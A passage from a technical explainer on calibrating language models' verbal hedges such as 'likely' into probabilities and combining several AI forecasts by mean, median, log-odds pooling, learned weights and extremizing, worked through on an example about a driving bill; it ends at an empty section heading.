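The sum runs over pairs of phrases, W is the similarity of the pair, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate for a rare phrase can thus draw on those for similar phrases. However, Duan and colleagues measure similarity by the share of "3-grams" that two phrases have in common, which for single words can only mean runs of three letters. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of six, a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty therefore pulls the estimates for these opposites together but not those for the synonyms. It is weak at their setting of γ = 0.005, but shrinking towards a human table avoids the problem.

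They judged the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Without any fitting, their human table beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. It scored 0.41 for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, so the answers that sounded more confident to a human reader were more often wrong. Fitting raised that score to about 0.6.

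Fitted on 300 questions from each set, VOCAL beat two other methods that need only one answer per question in five of six comparisons. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 0.715 with DeepSeek-V3.1, against 0.520 and 0.567 for the other two. Its table takes almost no computation to use once fitted, yet VOCAL was often level with methods that generate five answers and compare them, though some of those did better on trivia.

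The individual numbers in the table are much less convincing. For GPT-4o on science questions, VOCAL put "very likely" at 0.355 and "likely" at 0.000. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, it put "likely" at 0.997 and "highly likely" at 0.008. "Not completely confident" got 0.003 on the medical questions and 0.760 on the science questions, from the same model. Duan and colleagues interpret such gaps as evidence that models and people mean different things by the words. A simpler explanation is that 300 questions are too few for dozens of phrases, some of which, such as "because" and "typically", are hardly hedges. If "likely" had appeared in only two answers, both wrong, counting would give 0, while shrinkage with a weight of 20 would give 14/22 = 0.64.

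Two of their other results also suggest a shortage of data. Increasing the number of training questions from 100 to 500 raised the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60. In a calibration test with GPT-4o, VOCAL's average error fell from 0.13 to 0.03 after the researchers applied a further correction. Part of the initial error may come from the test itself, which first stretched the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1.

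Duan and colleagues fitted VOCAL to whether answers were correct, which makes its numbers unsuitable for a forecasting system. A model rarely gives an answer to which it assigns a low probability of being right, so the data contain little information about the lower half of the scale, which forecasters use all the time. The method would work for forecasts if a developer replaced z with the outcome of the event and used only the phrase that expresses the forecast.

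### Treating a phrase as a distribution

Where Wallsten and colleagues used membership functions for vague phrases, Wang and colleagues represent each phrase as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. The mean is α/(α + β), and larger parameters make the curve narrower. "Maybe", for example, could be Beta(2, 2), a broad hump around 0.5. For a phrase with mean m and standard deviation s in a survey, the parameters follow from

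α + β = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

With a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.11, "likely" becomes roughly Beta(11.4, 4.9).

Shrinkage uses the same curves. A human value of 0.70 with a weight of 20 cases is Beta(14, 6). Adding 33 events that happened and 7 that did not gives Beta(47, 13), with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 5 points. The survey curve is wide because readers disagree about the word, while Beta(47, 13) has width because 40 cases aren't enough to determine a frequency exactly.

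If an event's probability follows Beta(α, β), the chance that the event happens is the mean, α/(α + β), so the width of the distribution doesn't affect a single yes/no forecast. The width helps in deciding how far to trust an entry in the table, and in measuring calibration when there are few phrases. In the method of Wang and colleagues, each use of "likely" counts partly towards 0.65, partly towards 0.75 and so on, which produces a smooth calibration curve instead of a few isolated points.

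They also correct the words themselves. Their method calculates how much replacing one phrase with another would change the calibration error, then finds the set of replacements that reduces it most. For example, it might change 30% of a forecaster's uses of "likely" to "maybe". This suits human forecasters, who can't easily multiply their log-odds by 0.8. A program can use corrected numbers directly, and these were about as accurate as the corrected words. After fitting, GPT-4o's Brier score on the science questions was 0.17 or 0.18 with each of three methods.

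The most relevant test for forecasting involved radiologists. Wang and colleagues collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, with the scans in each pair taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the forecast and the more detailed CT report as the outcome. The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used words such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used words such as "likely", but this varied by condition. They were generally underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists also had their own favourite phrases and errors, so a single table of probabilities for the whole hospital would have been wrong for many of them.

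### A calibrator that also reads the question

Dai and colleagues built a calibrator that can adjust the same forecast differently depending on the question. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, that takes a question's text and another model's stated probability. It returns a mixture of five beta distributions over the event probability. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

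A model can't learn the variance from outcomes alone. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they predict a single outcome equally well, although the second is far wider. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and of prices over time on Polymarket, a prediction market. They trained on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026.

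| Forecasts for the test questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, as stated | 0.146 |
| After Platt scaling (one formula for all forecasts) | 0.129 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes only | 0.128 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 |

Since 83% of the test questions resolved no, always answering 17% would have scored 0.141, better than Claude's own forecasts. Any correction that lowered the forecasts would have helped, and the calibrator scored only slightly better than Platt scaling. It also ranked the events slightly better. Platt scaling can't change the ranking because it applies a single formula that keeps the forecasts in order.

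The calibrator takes numbers, and Dai and colleagues did not test it with phrases. A developer could first convert "likely" to a number with a fitted table, or train a similar model on the phrase itself. Two of their side experiments are relevant to that choice. Removing the initial forecast worsened the calibrator's score to 0.140, about the same as always answering 17%. Adding the forecaster's written reasoning made almost no difference (0.125 against 0.126). So nearly all the usable information in Claude's forecasts was in the number.

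### What breaks a fitted table

A fitted table describes one model with one prompt on one mix of questions. Changing any of these can make the table inaccurate without causing a visible error.

New versions of a model seem to divide up the scale differently from earlier ones in the same family. When Petridis and colleagues had models turn numbers into phrases and back, GPT-5.1 returned 19 different numbers, GPT-5.4 returned 9 and GPT-5.5 returned 15. Tables do transfer between models to some extent. Duan and colleagues fitted VOCAL on one model's answers to science questions and applied it to another's, and the AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72. But AUROC measures only ranking, so the probabilities could still have been far off.

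Small changes to the prompt may be harmless. Liu and colleagues reworded their prompt in five ways for two small models, and the results barely changed. But all five versions asked for an answer with one hedge. A prompt that lists permitted phrases, or stops asking for hedges, changes which phrases appear and when. Wang and Zhang warn that a model's hedges may reflect a learned style of communication, which would make them sensitive to instructions.

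The evidence that fitted numbers can fail on new questions is strongest when the mix of topics changes. When Liu and colleagues applied a table from one question set to another, the average calibration error rose from 8.2 to 17.7 points, slightly worse than when they asked the models for a number. The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set (average correlation 0.76). Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in forecasts. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling fitted on the earlier questions increased the calibration error of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator, which reads the question, reduced it to 0.059.

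Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half of the events in the fitting questions happened, and that "likely" came out at 0.78, or odds of about 3.55. Because the starting odds were 1, the phrase's likelihood ratio is also 3.55. In a set where only 20% of events happen, the starting odds are 0.25. If the model uses "likely" in the same way there, the odds after a "likely" are 0.25 × 3.55 = 0.89, a probability of 0.47. A good forecaster would already allow for the lower base rate and write "likely" less often, so the right number is probably somewhere between 0.47 and 0.78. Most bills in Congress fail, so a table fitted on general news questions could easily give probabilities that are too high for them.

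The best protection against an outdated table is to store the model version, prompt and topic with every forecast, along with the phrase and the outcome. When the version, prompt or topic changes, the old table can replace the human one in the shrinkage formula. If a new version of the model has called ten events likely and five happened, an old value of 0.78 with a weight of 20 gives (5 + 20 × 0.78)/(10 + 20) = 0.69. The same formula works for separate topics. For example, the value for legislation can start at the value for all questions and change as bills pass or fail.

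The five models that reported on the driving bill have no such record, so their phrases keep the survey values.

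## Combining several forecasts into one

Replacing the phrases in the five reports on the driving bill with survey values gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20 that the bill will pass. Pooling combines several probabilities for one event into a single probability. A developer can do this with a line of arithmetic or by having another language model read all the reports, but the arithmetic is hard to beat.

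### The pooling formulas

Five formulas cover most practice. For k forecasts p₁ to pₖ:

- The mean is (p₁ + … + pₖ)/k.
- The median is the middle forecast after sorting, or the mean of the middle two if k is even.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest.
- The log-odds average takes the mean, L, of the forecasts' log-odds and converts it back to a probability.
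- A weighted pool is w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ, where the weights usually add up to 1. The same can be done with log-odds.

| Pool | Calculation for the five reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.10/5 | 0.62 |
| Median | third of 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.70)/3 | 0.67 |
| Log-odds average | L = 2.91/5 = 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Weighted pool, "unlikely" counted twice | (2.90 + 2 × 0.20)/6 | 0.55 |

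The results differ mainly because the methods give different weight to the one pessimistic report. The median would stay at 0.70 even if "unlikely" became "almost impossible", because it depends only on that report being below the middle. This is useful when an outlier is likely to be a mistake, such as a misread phrase, but a drawback when the outlier reflects information the other forecasts lack.

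The evidence on whether to use the mean or the median varies with who is forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on surveys of human forecasters. For the general public, with about 49 answers per question, the median had a better Brier score (0.145) than the mean (0.159). For superforecasters, the two were almost level (0.111 for the median and 0.112 for the mean). With 15 language models, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found that the mean did better, scoring 0.313 against 0.343 for the median. The median seems to help when some answers are far off, as in a public survey.

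The log-odds average gives confident forecasts more weight, and theory supports it if the forecasters are well calibrated and their judgments are independent given the outcome. Five models that read the same news are unlikely to meet either condition. When Murphy pooled five runs of one agent, the log-odds average scored slightly better than the mean on ForecastBench, but not consistently.

Some studies also test the harmonic mean, but it is a poor choice for probabilities because its results for an event and its opposite may not add up to 1. It gives the bill a 0.47 chance of passing, and a 0.24 chance of failing when applied to the chances of failure.

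### How one extreme phrase moves the pool

The survey value for "highly likely" is 0.90, but another source could give a higher or lower value. The table varies this value and keeps the other four reports fixed.

| Value for "highly likely" | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
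| 0.999 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1 |

Moving a forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to its log-odds, as much as moving it from 0.50 to 0.91. People who write "highly likely" don't mean to distinguish between 0.99 and 0.999, yet the choice between them moves the log-odds average by 8 percentage points. This is a strong argument for using the plain mean when the numbers come from words.

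A phrase mapped to exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the pooled forecast is 1 regardless of the other four reports, unless one of them maps to 0, which makes the average undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets the pooled forecast to whichever of 0 or 1 appears, or to 0.5 if both do. It is better for a forecasting system to cap the values before pooling. Murphy's agent submits only forecasts between 0.02 and 0.98.

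The cap is the probability assigned to a report of "certain", so its value affects the combined forecast. If the second report had been "certain", a cap of 0.98 would give a log-odds average of 0.72, and a cap of 0.999 would give 0.82. A sensible cap reflects how often events that the model called certain failed to happen.

Some systems record a forecast of 0.5 when an agent crashes. If four runs give 0.95 and the fifth crashes, recording 0.5 lowers the mean to 0.86 and the log-odds average to 0.91. Leaving out the failed run avoids this.

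### Why averaging lowers the Brier score

The case for the mean rests on an exact identity, which holds for any forecasts and either outcome. With p̄ for the mean,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the mean. That distance can't be negative, so the mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the average squared error.

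The distance term for the five reports is 0.054, so the mean forecast's Brier score is 0.054 lower than the members' average score whether or not the bill passes. If the bill fails, the mean forecast scores 0.384 and the members average 0.438. If it passes, the scores are 0.144 and 0.198.

The pool is being compared with its average member, not its best one. If the bill fails, the "unlikely" report alone scores 0.04, far better than any pool. But nobody knows in advance which report will be best, and a system that picks one at random has an expected score equal to the average.

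More disagreement among forecasts does not necessarily make the combined forecast more accurate. Adding a wild forecast increases the distance term in the identity, but it also increases the average error, often by more. Douven cites forecasting data in which the crowd's error tended to be larger when the forecasts were more spread out.

Murphy points out that the proof does not cover the log-odds average. Suppose one forecaster says 0.50, another says 0.98, and the event doesn't happen. Their average Brier score is 0.61. The mean forecast, 0.74, scores 0.55, but the log-odds average, 0.875, scores 0.77, which is worse than their average. Under the logarithmic score, both the mean and the log-odds average always do at least as well as the forecasters' average score.

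### Why ten runs do not count as ten forecasters

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions and leaves errors that the forecasters share. If all the forecasters' errors have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, then averaging k of them reduces the variance as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models. By this formula, three such models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters and five are worth 1.23. Even an endless supply would be worth only 1/0.77 = 1.3, which is the figure the paper gives for three. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an upset surprises every forecaster at once, however independently they worked.

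Repeated runs of one model share its training, its tendencies and often its search results. Combining them still helps, mainly by reducing the effect of errors specific to one run, such as missing an article or choosing a poor base rate. Alur and colleagues found that, on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the Brier score fell sharply from one run to five but only modestly from five to fifteen.

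Different models given the same news can also produce redundant forecasts. The four optimistic reports on the driving bill might all rest on one article about a deal between party leaders. It would then be reasonable to average those four first, which gives 0.725, and then average that with the 0.20. The result is 0.46, compared with 0.62 when all five count equally. Information overlap, the extent to which forecasters rely on the same evidence, can therefore matter more than the choice of formula, and it cannot be determined from the five numbers alone.

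A developer can reduce the overlap by giving each agent its own share of the evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites work in which this avoided the herding that occurred when all the agents saw the same material.

### Choosing models that disagree

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, studied how to allocate five forecasts per question across five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model they had trained further on forecasting questions. They work at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters. Every model received the same research on 113 Metaculus questions, so any diversity in the forecasts had to come from the models.

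Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

They measured how much each member mattered by removing it and finding the best team without it. Their score runs from 0 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight.

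| Model removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| The specially trained model | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could replace each other. The team was chosen and scored on the same 113 questions, without confidence intervals, so the ranking is more believable than the exact losses.

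A little algebra shows when a weaker model helps. Let a and b be the Brier scores of the better and the worse forecaster, and c the average product of their errors, (p₁ − y)(p₂ − y). Their mean has a Brier score of

(a + b + 2c)/4

which beats the better forecaster alone when b + 2c is less than 3a. Suppose the better model scores 0.15, the worse one 0.17, and their errors overlap by 0.77, so that c is 0.77 × √(ab) = 0.123. The mean scores 0.141, an improvement on both. If the worse model scores 0.25 instead, the mean scores 0.175, and the better model should have worked alone.

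Differences in skill may explain why combining forecasts rarely helped in one study, which seems to contradict the other results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had language models and people rank business ventures by how well they would do. The models differed greatly in skill, and combining them rarely beat the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one. A pool of all 20 models did worse than Gemini alone. Only adding the nearly equal GPT-5 Mini helped, raising the correlation to 0.77, and that gain was not statistically significant. Ranking ventures is a different task from giving event probabilities, but in both, combining a strong forecaster with much weaker ones may not help.

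### Learning the weights

A weighted pool can give a weak model less weight instead of excluding it. In the example above, as the worse model's score rises from 0.17 to 0.25, the better model's best weight rises from about 64% to 99%. In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights from past questions.

The largest test of combining language models' forecasts is by Peng and colleagues, published in September 2026. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups, so that all the models in a group had answered the same thousand or more subquestions. In each group, they set aside the model with the best test score and asked whether any two of the others could match it when combined. They fitted the weights on half of the subquestions and tested them on the other half.

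| Pool of two weaker models | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Log-odds average | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

Learned weights clearly beat equal ones here, and a pair nearly always did at least as well as both of its members. The headline figure of 11 out of 16 is more generous, because each group offered about 70 pairs and Peng and colleagues identified the successful ones from their test scores. A developer who had to choose a pair beforehand could expect something closer to the 28%. The random split could also put closely related subquestions on both sides, such as whether it rains in both of two cities and whether it rains in only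 one.

The learned weights set each model's influence, but they can also lower the combined forecast, because Peng and colleagues did not require them to add up to 1 and they often came to less. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.38 and QwQ-32B with 0.41. If both models forecast 100%, the combined forecast would be 79%. That pair scored 0.137, against 0.153 for the group's best single model. Part of the gain probably comes from lowering forecasts that were generally too high, but Peng and colleagues recalibrated the weaker models one at a time and concluded that this effect could not explain most of the improvement.

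Larger pools added little. Three models were enough in 12 of the 16 groups, and four or five were enough in 11. The gains were larger in finance than in politics. The best single models in finance scored between 0.21 and 0.25, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, while those in politics scored between 0.08 and 0.11 and had less room to improve.

Douven's study shows how learned weights can look better than they are. Fifteen models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, forecast questions from the play-money market Manifold without search. Douven fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended.

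| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (learned weights) | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Only the logistic regression did better, and only by 0.009. It also did better than the mean overall, but on only 46 of the 94 questions.

Douven's explanation is that the learned pool exploits differences between the models. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the pooled forecast. A formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's scored 0.243, almost as good as the pool of all fifteen.

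But that formula can only return probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, whatever the two models forecast. On questions where the models were confidently wrong, any forecast near 0.5 would score better than theirs, so the result could also mean that the learned pools mostly learned to keep their forecasts near 0.5. Some models may also have seen the outcomes of the older questions in training, in which case the weights reflect memorized outcomes as well as forecasting skill.

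A small number of past outcomes is a poor basis for setting weights. Alur and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of their system's forecast and the market price on 76 questions. It scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075 on its own. On the 1,610 harder market questions, the same method gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the price 0.67. This combination scored 0.106, better than the system (0.126) or the price (0.111) alone, so including the system helped even though it was less accurate than the price.

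Equal weights are the right default for a new system and for the five driving reports, whose authors have no track record. As outcomes accumulate, the weights can gradually become unequal, just as a fitted table gradually moves away from the human values.

Weighting forecasts equally also has some support. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a live forecasting tournament. According to Douven, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. With 31 questions, the study could have detected only a large difference, but it showed that the median of several models is worth trying.

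### Letting a model reconcile the forecasts

Instead of a formula, a developer can ask a language model to read all the forecasts and settle on one. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, is the best-documented attempt. It works in four steps:

1. Ten agents, by default all running OpenAI's o3, research the question independently. Each decides what to search for in the light of what it has already found.
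2. Each agent writes up its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A supervisor, another call to a language model, reads the reasoning, lists the points on which the agents disagree, and runs its own searches to settle them. It then gives a new probability and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new probability only if the confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten.
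4. A statistical correction moves the result away from 0.5.

Alur and colleagues tested the pooling steps on 498 questions from ForecastBench, before the final correction.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean of ten | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reasons over the ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
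| The supervisor that searches again | 0.1125 |

The mean, trimmed mean and median performed almost equally well. Two of the three ways of using a model to combine the forecasts did worse than any of these. Having the model pick the best forecast hardly improved on a single run, which scored 0.1199 in that comparison. Having it reason over the ten forecasts recovered only part of the benefit of averaging. Alur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to outliers.

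Only the supervisor that ran new searches beat the mean, by 0.0015, about a third of what averaging had already gained. That system also fell back on the mean whenever the supervisor's confidence was not high. As Alur and colleagues describe them, the other two methods had no such fallback, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of new evidence from the benefit of overruling the mean only rarely.

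Murphy tried a similar supervisor on ForecastBench. It read the reasoning from all the runs, without their probabilities, and could search to resolve disagreements, but it did worse than the simple mean. Murphy describes this as a preliminary result and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence, but it comes from outside the team that built the method. The two systems used different models and search tools. If Murphy's version always adopted the supervisor's answer, the lack of a fallback could also explain the difference.

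Together, the two results make the mean the baseline for other methods. A supervisor is optional, and each developer has to test it on their own questions. It requires at least one more model call and several more searches per question.

### When to combine the reasoning instead of the numbers

Combining only the forecasters' probabilities is enough when they have seen much the same evidence and differ only in how they weigh it. Their disagreement is then mostly noise, which averaging removes with little computation. A model that reads ten of their written reports has nothing to add and may be swayed by the most striking one.

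The written reasoning is worth reading when it contains something that a probability can't carry:

- One forecaster has found a decisive fact, as in Murphy's "Gulf of America" question, where the mean hid the one run that had noticed the hand-edited maps. A reader who saw that run's reasoning could have checked the point and revised the forecast.
- The reports contradict each other on a point that a search can settle, such as whether a committee has already voted.
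- Several reports rest on the same source. Only the text shows it.
- A report has answered a different question, for example whether the bill will pass "eventually".

All of these need a model that can check claims, not just judge how well they are written. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that, in the research it reviews, discussion between models improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

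The supervisor should receive each report's probability, exact wording and reasoning, because hedges are among the first things models drop when they summarize each other. It should start from the mean of the probabilities and state which new fact justifies any departure from it.

The fifth report on the driving bill, for example, put the chance of passage at 70% if Congress attaches the bill to the year-end spending package and 5% if not. A supervisor can look up whether the package has been finalized. If Congress has left the bill out, the right forecast is probably close to 5%, which is lower than any average of forecasts between 20% and 90%. If the search doesn't answer the question, the forecast stays at the mean, 62%.

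## Extremizing and recalibrating the combined forecast

The mean of the five reports gives the driving bill a 62% chance of passing. Some forecasting systems would then extremize this number, which means moving it further from 50%. One common setting would turn 62% into 70%. Extremizing is a form of recalibration, which adjusts forecasts by a rule so that they better match observed frequencies. There are good theoretical reasons to extremize, but recent tests have had conflicting results on whether it helps language models.

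### Why an average can be too cautious

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, explain the problem with a coin whose frequency of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two forecasters each see a different flip and estimate the chance of heads. A forecaster who sees heads should answer 2/3. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but two heads and no tails justify a forecast of 3/4. Each forecaster was right to stay close to 1/2 after seeing one flip, but averaging keeps the combined forecast just as close to 1/2 even though it is based on two flips.

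The problem goes beyond coins. Peng and colleagues credit Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing why an average may need recalibration even when every forecast in it is calibrated. A little algebra gives the reason. When a calibrated forecaster says p, the event happens a share p of the time, so over many questions the average of p × y equals the average of p². Taking the mean over all the forecasters gives

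average of p̄y = average of p̄² + D

where p̄ is the pooled forecast and D is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. This is the same distance that makes averaging improve the Brier score. If the pool were calibrated, D would have to be zero, so a pool of calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree is never calibrated.

The algebra also gives the size of the correction. The straight line that best predicts outcomes from p̄ has a slope of 1 + D/V, where V is the variance of the pooled forecast across questions. Because the slope is above 1, the pooled forecast should move away from the overall rate of events. In the coin example, D is 1/108 and V is 1/54, so the slope is 1.5. Multiplying the distance between 1/2 and 2/3 by 1.5 moves the forecast from 2/3 to 3/4.

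Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in a 2014 paper. The first is the missing information in the coin example. As Neyman and Roughgarden summarize it, each forecaster allows for facts that only others know, and a simple average doesn't combine those facts. The second, in Peng and colleagues' summary, is compression of the probability scale. If the right forecast is 0.95, an error can raise it by at most 0.05 but can lower it by much more, so the errors don't cancel and the average ends up below 0.95 even if everyone has read the same evidence.

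### Independent and identical evidence

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Suppose an event had even odds before anyone saw the evidence. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster's log-odds then equal the log of the likelihood ratio of their evidence. Averaging log-odds therefore amounts to averaging their evidence, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) points out.

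The extremizing factor is the number that multiplies the forecasters' average log-odds. If the evidence of k forecasters is independent given the outcome, their likelihood ratios multiply and their log-odds add. The correct combined log-odds is then k times the average, so the factor is k. If they all have the same evidence, the average needs no change and the factor is 1.

The log-odds of the five driving reports add up to 2.91, which would put the bill's chance at 95% if their evidence were independent. The average is 0.58, which would put it at 64% if the reports all relied on the same articles and differed only by noise. Five models reading the news about one bill are surely closer to the second case.

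*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calculates the best factor for two sources in several settings.

| Setting | Best factor |
|---|---|
| Calibrated reports, independent evidence | 2 |
| Underconfident reports that state half of the justified log-odds | 4 |
| One shared observation and one private observation each | 1.2 |

When forecasts rest on partly shared evidence, even the best constant factor loses 0.044 bits per round compared with a forecaster who sees all the observations. The right correction depends on each round's shared observation, so no constant can be right every time.

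All this assumed an even prior, the probability before any evidence. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives an example with a prior of 0.8, or odds of 4, in which two forecasters each report 8/9, or odds of 8. Each forecaster's evidence has doubled the odds, so together they justify odds of 16, a probability of 94.1%. Adding the log-odds gives odds of 64, or 98.5%, because it counts the prior twice. The general formula is

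L = L₀ + d(L̄ − L₀)

where L₀ is the log-odds of the prior, L̄ the average log-odds and d the factor. Extremizing should therefore move a forecast away from the prior, which may be far from 50%.

The prior can matter more than anything else. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of three equally trusted weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Averaging their log-odds gives 31%. If the models' evidence were independent, the combined forecast would be 8% with a prior of 50%, but 87% with a prior of 10%.

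### One multiplier, with or without a constant

Satopää and colleagues (2014) proposed a rule with a single parameter, a, which multiplies the average log-odds:

ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = a × L̄

A value above 1 extremizes, a value below 1 moves the forecast towards 50%, and 1 changes nothing.

Platt scaling is a more general recalibration. It takes one forecast with log-odds L and returns aL + b, where a and b are constants. Alur and colleagues show that the two methods coincide when the forecast is the log-odds average and b is zero. They differ when the forecast is a plain mean. For example, with a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0, the mean of the driving reports goes from 0.62 to 0.70, while their log-odds average goes from 0.64 to 0.73. Alur and colleagues chose Platt scaling because they could apply it after their supervisor model had revised the forecast.

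The constant determines which forecast stays unchanged. Setting b = −(a − 1)L₀ leaves the prior unchanged, as the general formula requires. Without a constant, the unchanged forecast is 50%, which can move other forecasts in the wrong direction. Suppose a pool gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, and only 10% of similar bills pass. The forecasters' evidence favors this bill, so if that evidence is partly independent, pooling it should raise the forecast above 30%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 without a constant lowers the forecast to 19%, while applying the same factor around the 10% prior raises it to 54%.

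Peng and colleagues' learned log-odds weights need not add up to 1, so fitting them to past outcomes also sets the extremizing factor. Two weights of 0.9, for example, would average the log-odds and multiply the average by 1.8. A pool like this already extremizes, so it needs no further factor.

### Where √3 came from

Alur and colleagues took the factor √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden, who had derived it for a different purpose. Neyman and Roughgarden studied forecasts of real-valued quantities, such as GDP growth, and corrected the plain mean:

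corrected forecast = mean + (d − 1)(mean − prior)

They measured each formula by how much it improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. They looked for the d that makes this share largest in the worst case.

No formula can guarantee anything if the experts' information is useful only in combination. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assumed a form of diminishing returns, in which an expert's information is worth less the more of the others' information is already known.

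The proof starts from an identity the previous section used, that the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error minus the spread. Under diminishing returns, either the forecasts differ a lot, so that averaging helps, or each forecast is already much better than the prior. Choosing d to do as well as possible in the worst mixture of the two gives, for k experts,

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

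The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. It is a compromise between 1, the appropriate factor when the experts share the same evidence, and k, the appropriate factor when k experts have independent evidence.

For five experts, the formula guarantees 41% of the possible improvement, compared with 34% for the plain mean. Without the prior, no method can guarantee more than 36%, so most of the advantage comes from knowing the prior. Systems that multiply log-odds by √3 without adding a constant leave the prior out.

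The √3 factor was not meant for log-odds. Neyman and Roughgarden say in a footnote that methods for extremizing probabilities are not their setting. Applied to probabilities, their formula can give impossible values. With ten forecasters and a prior of 0.5, it would turn a mean of 0.95 into 1.23. Switching to log-odds avoids this and makes little difference near 50%. With an even prior and a factor of √3, the original formula moves 0.62 to 0.71, and the log-odds version moves it to 0.70. √3 is a reasonable starting guess for log-odds, but the original formula's guarantee doesn't apply there.

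### What √3 does to a forecast

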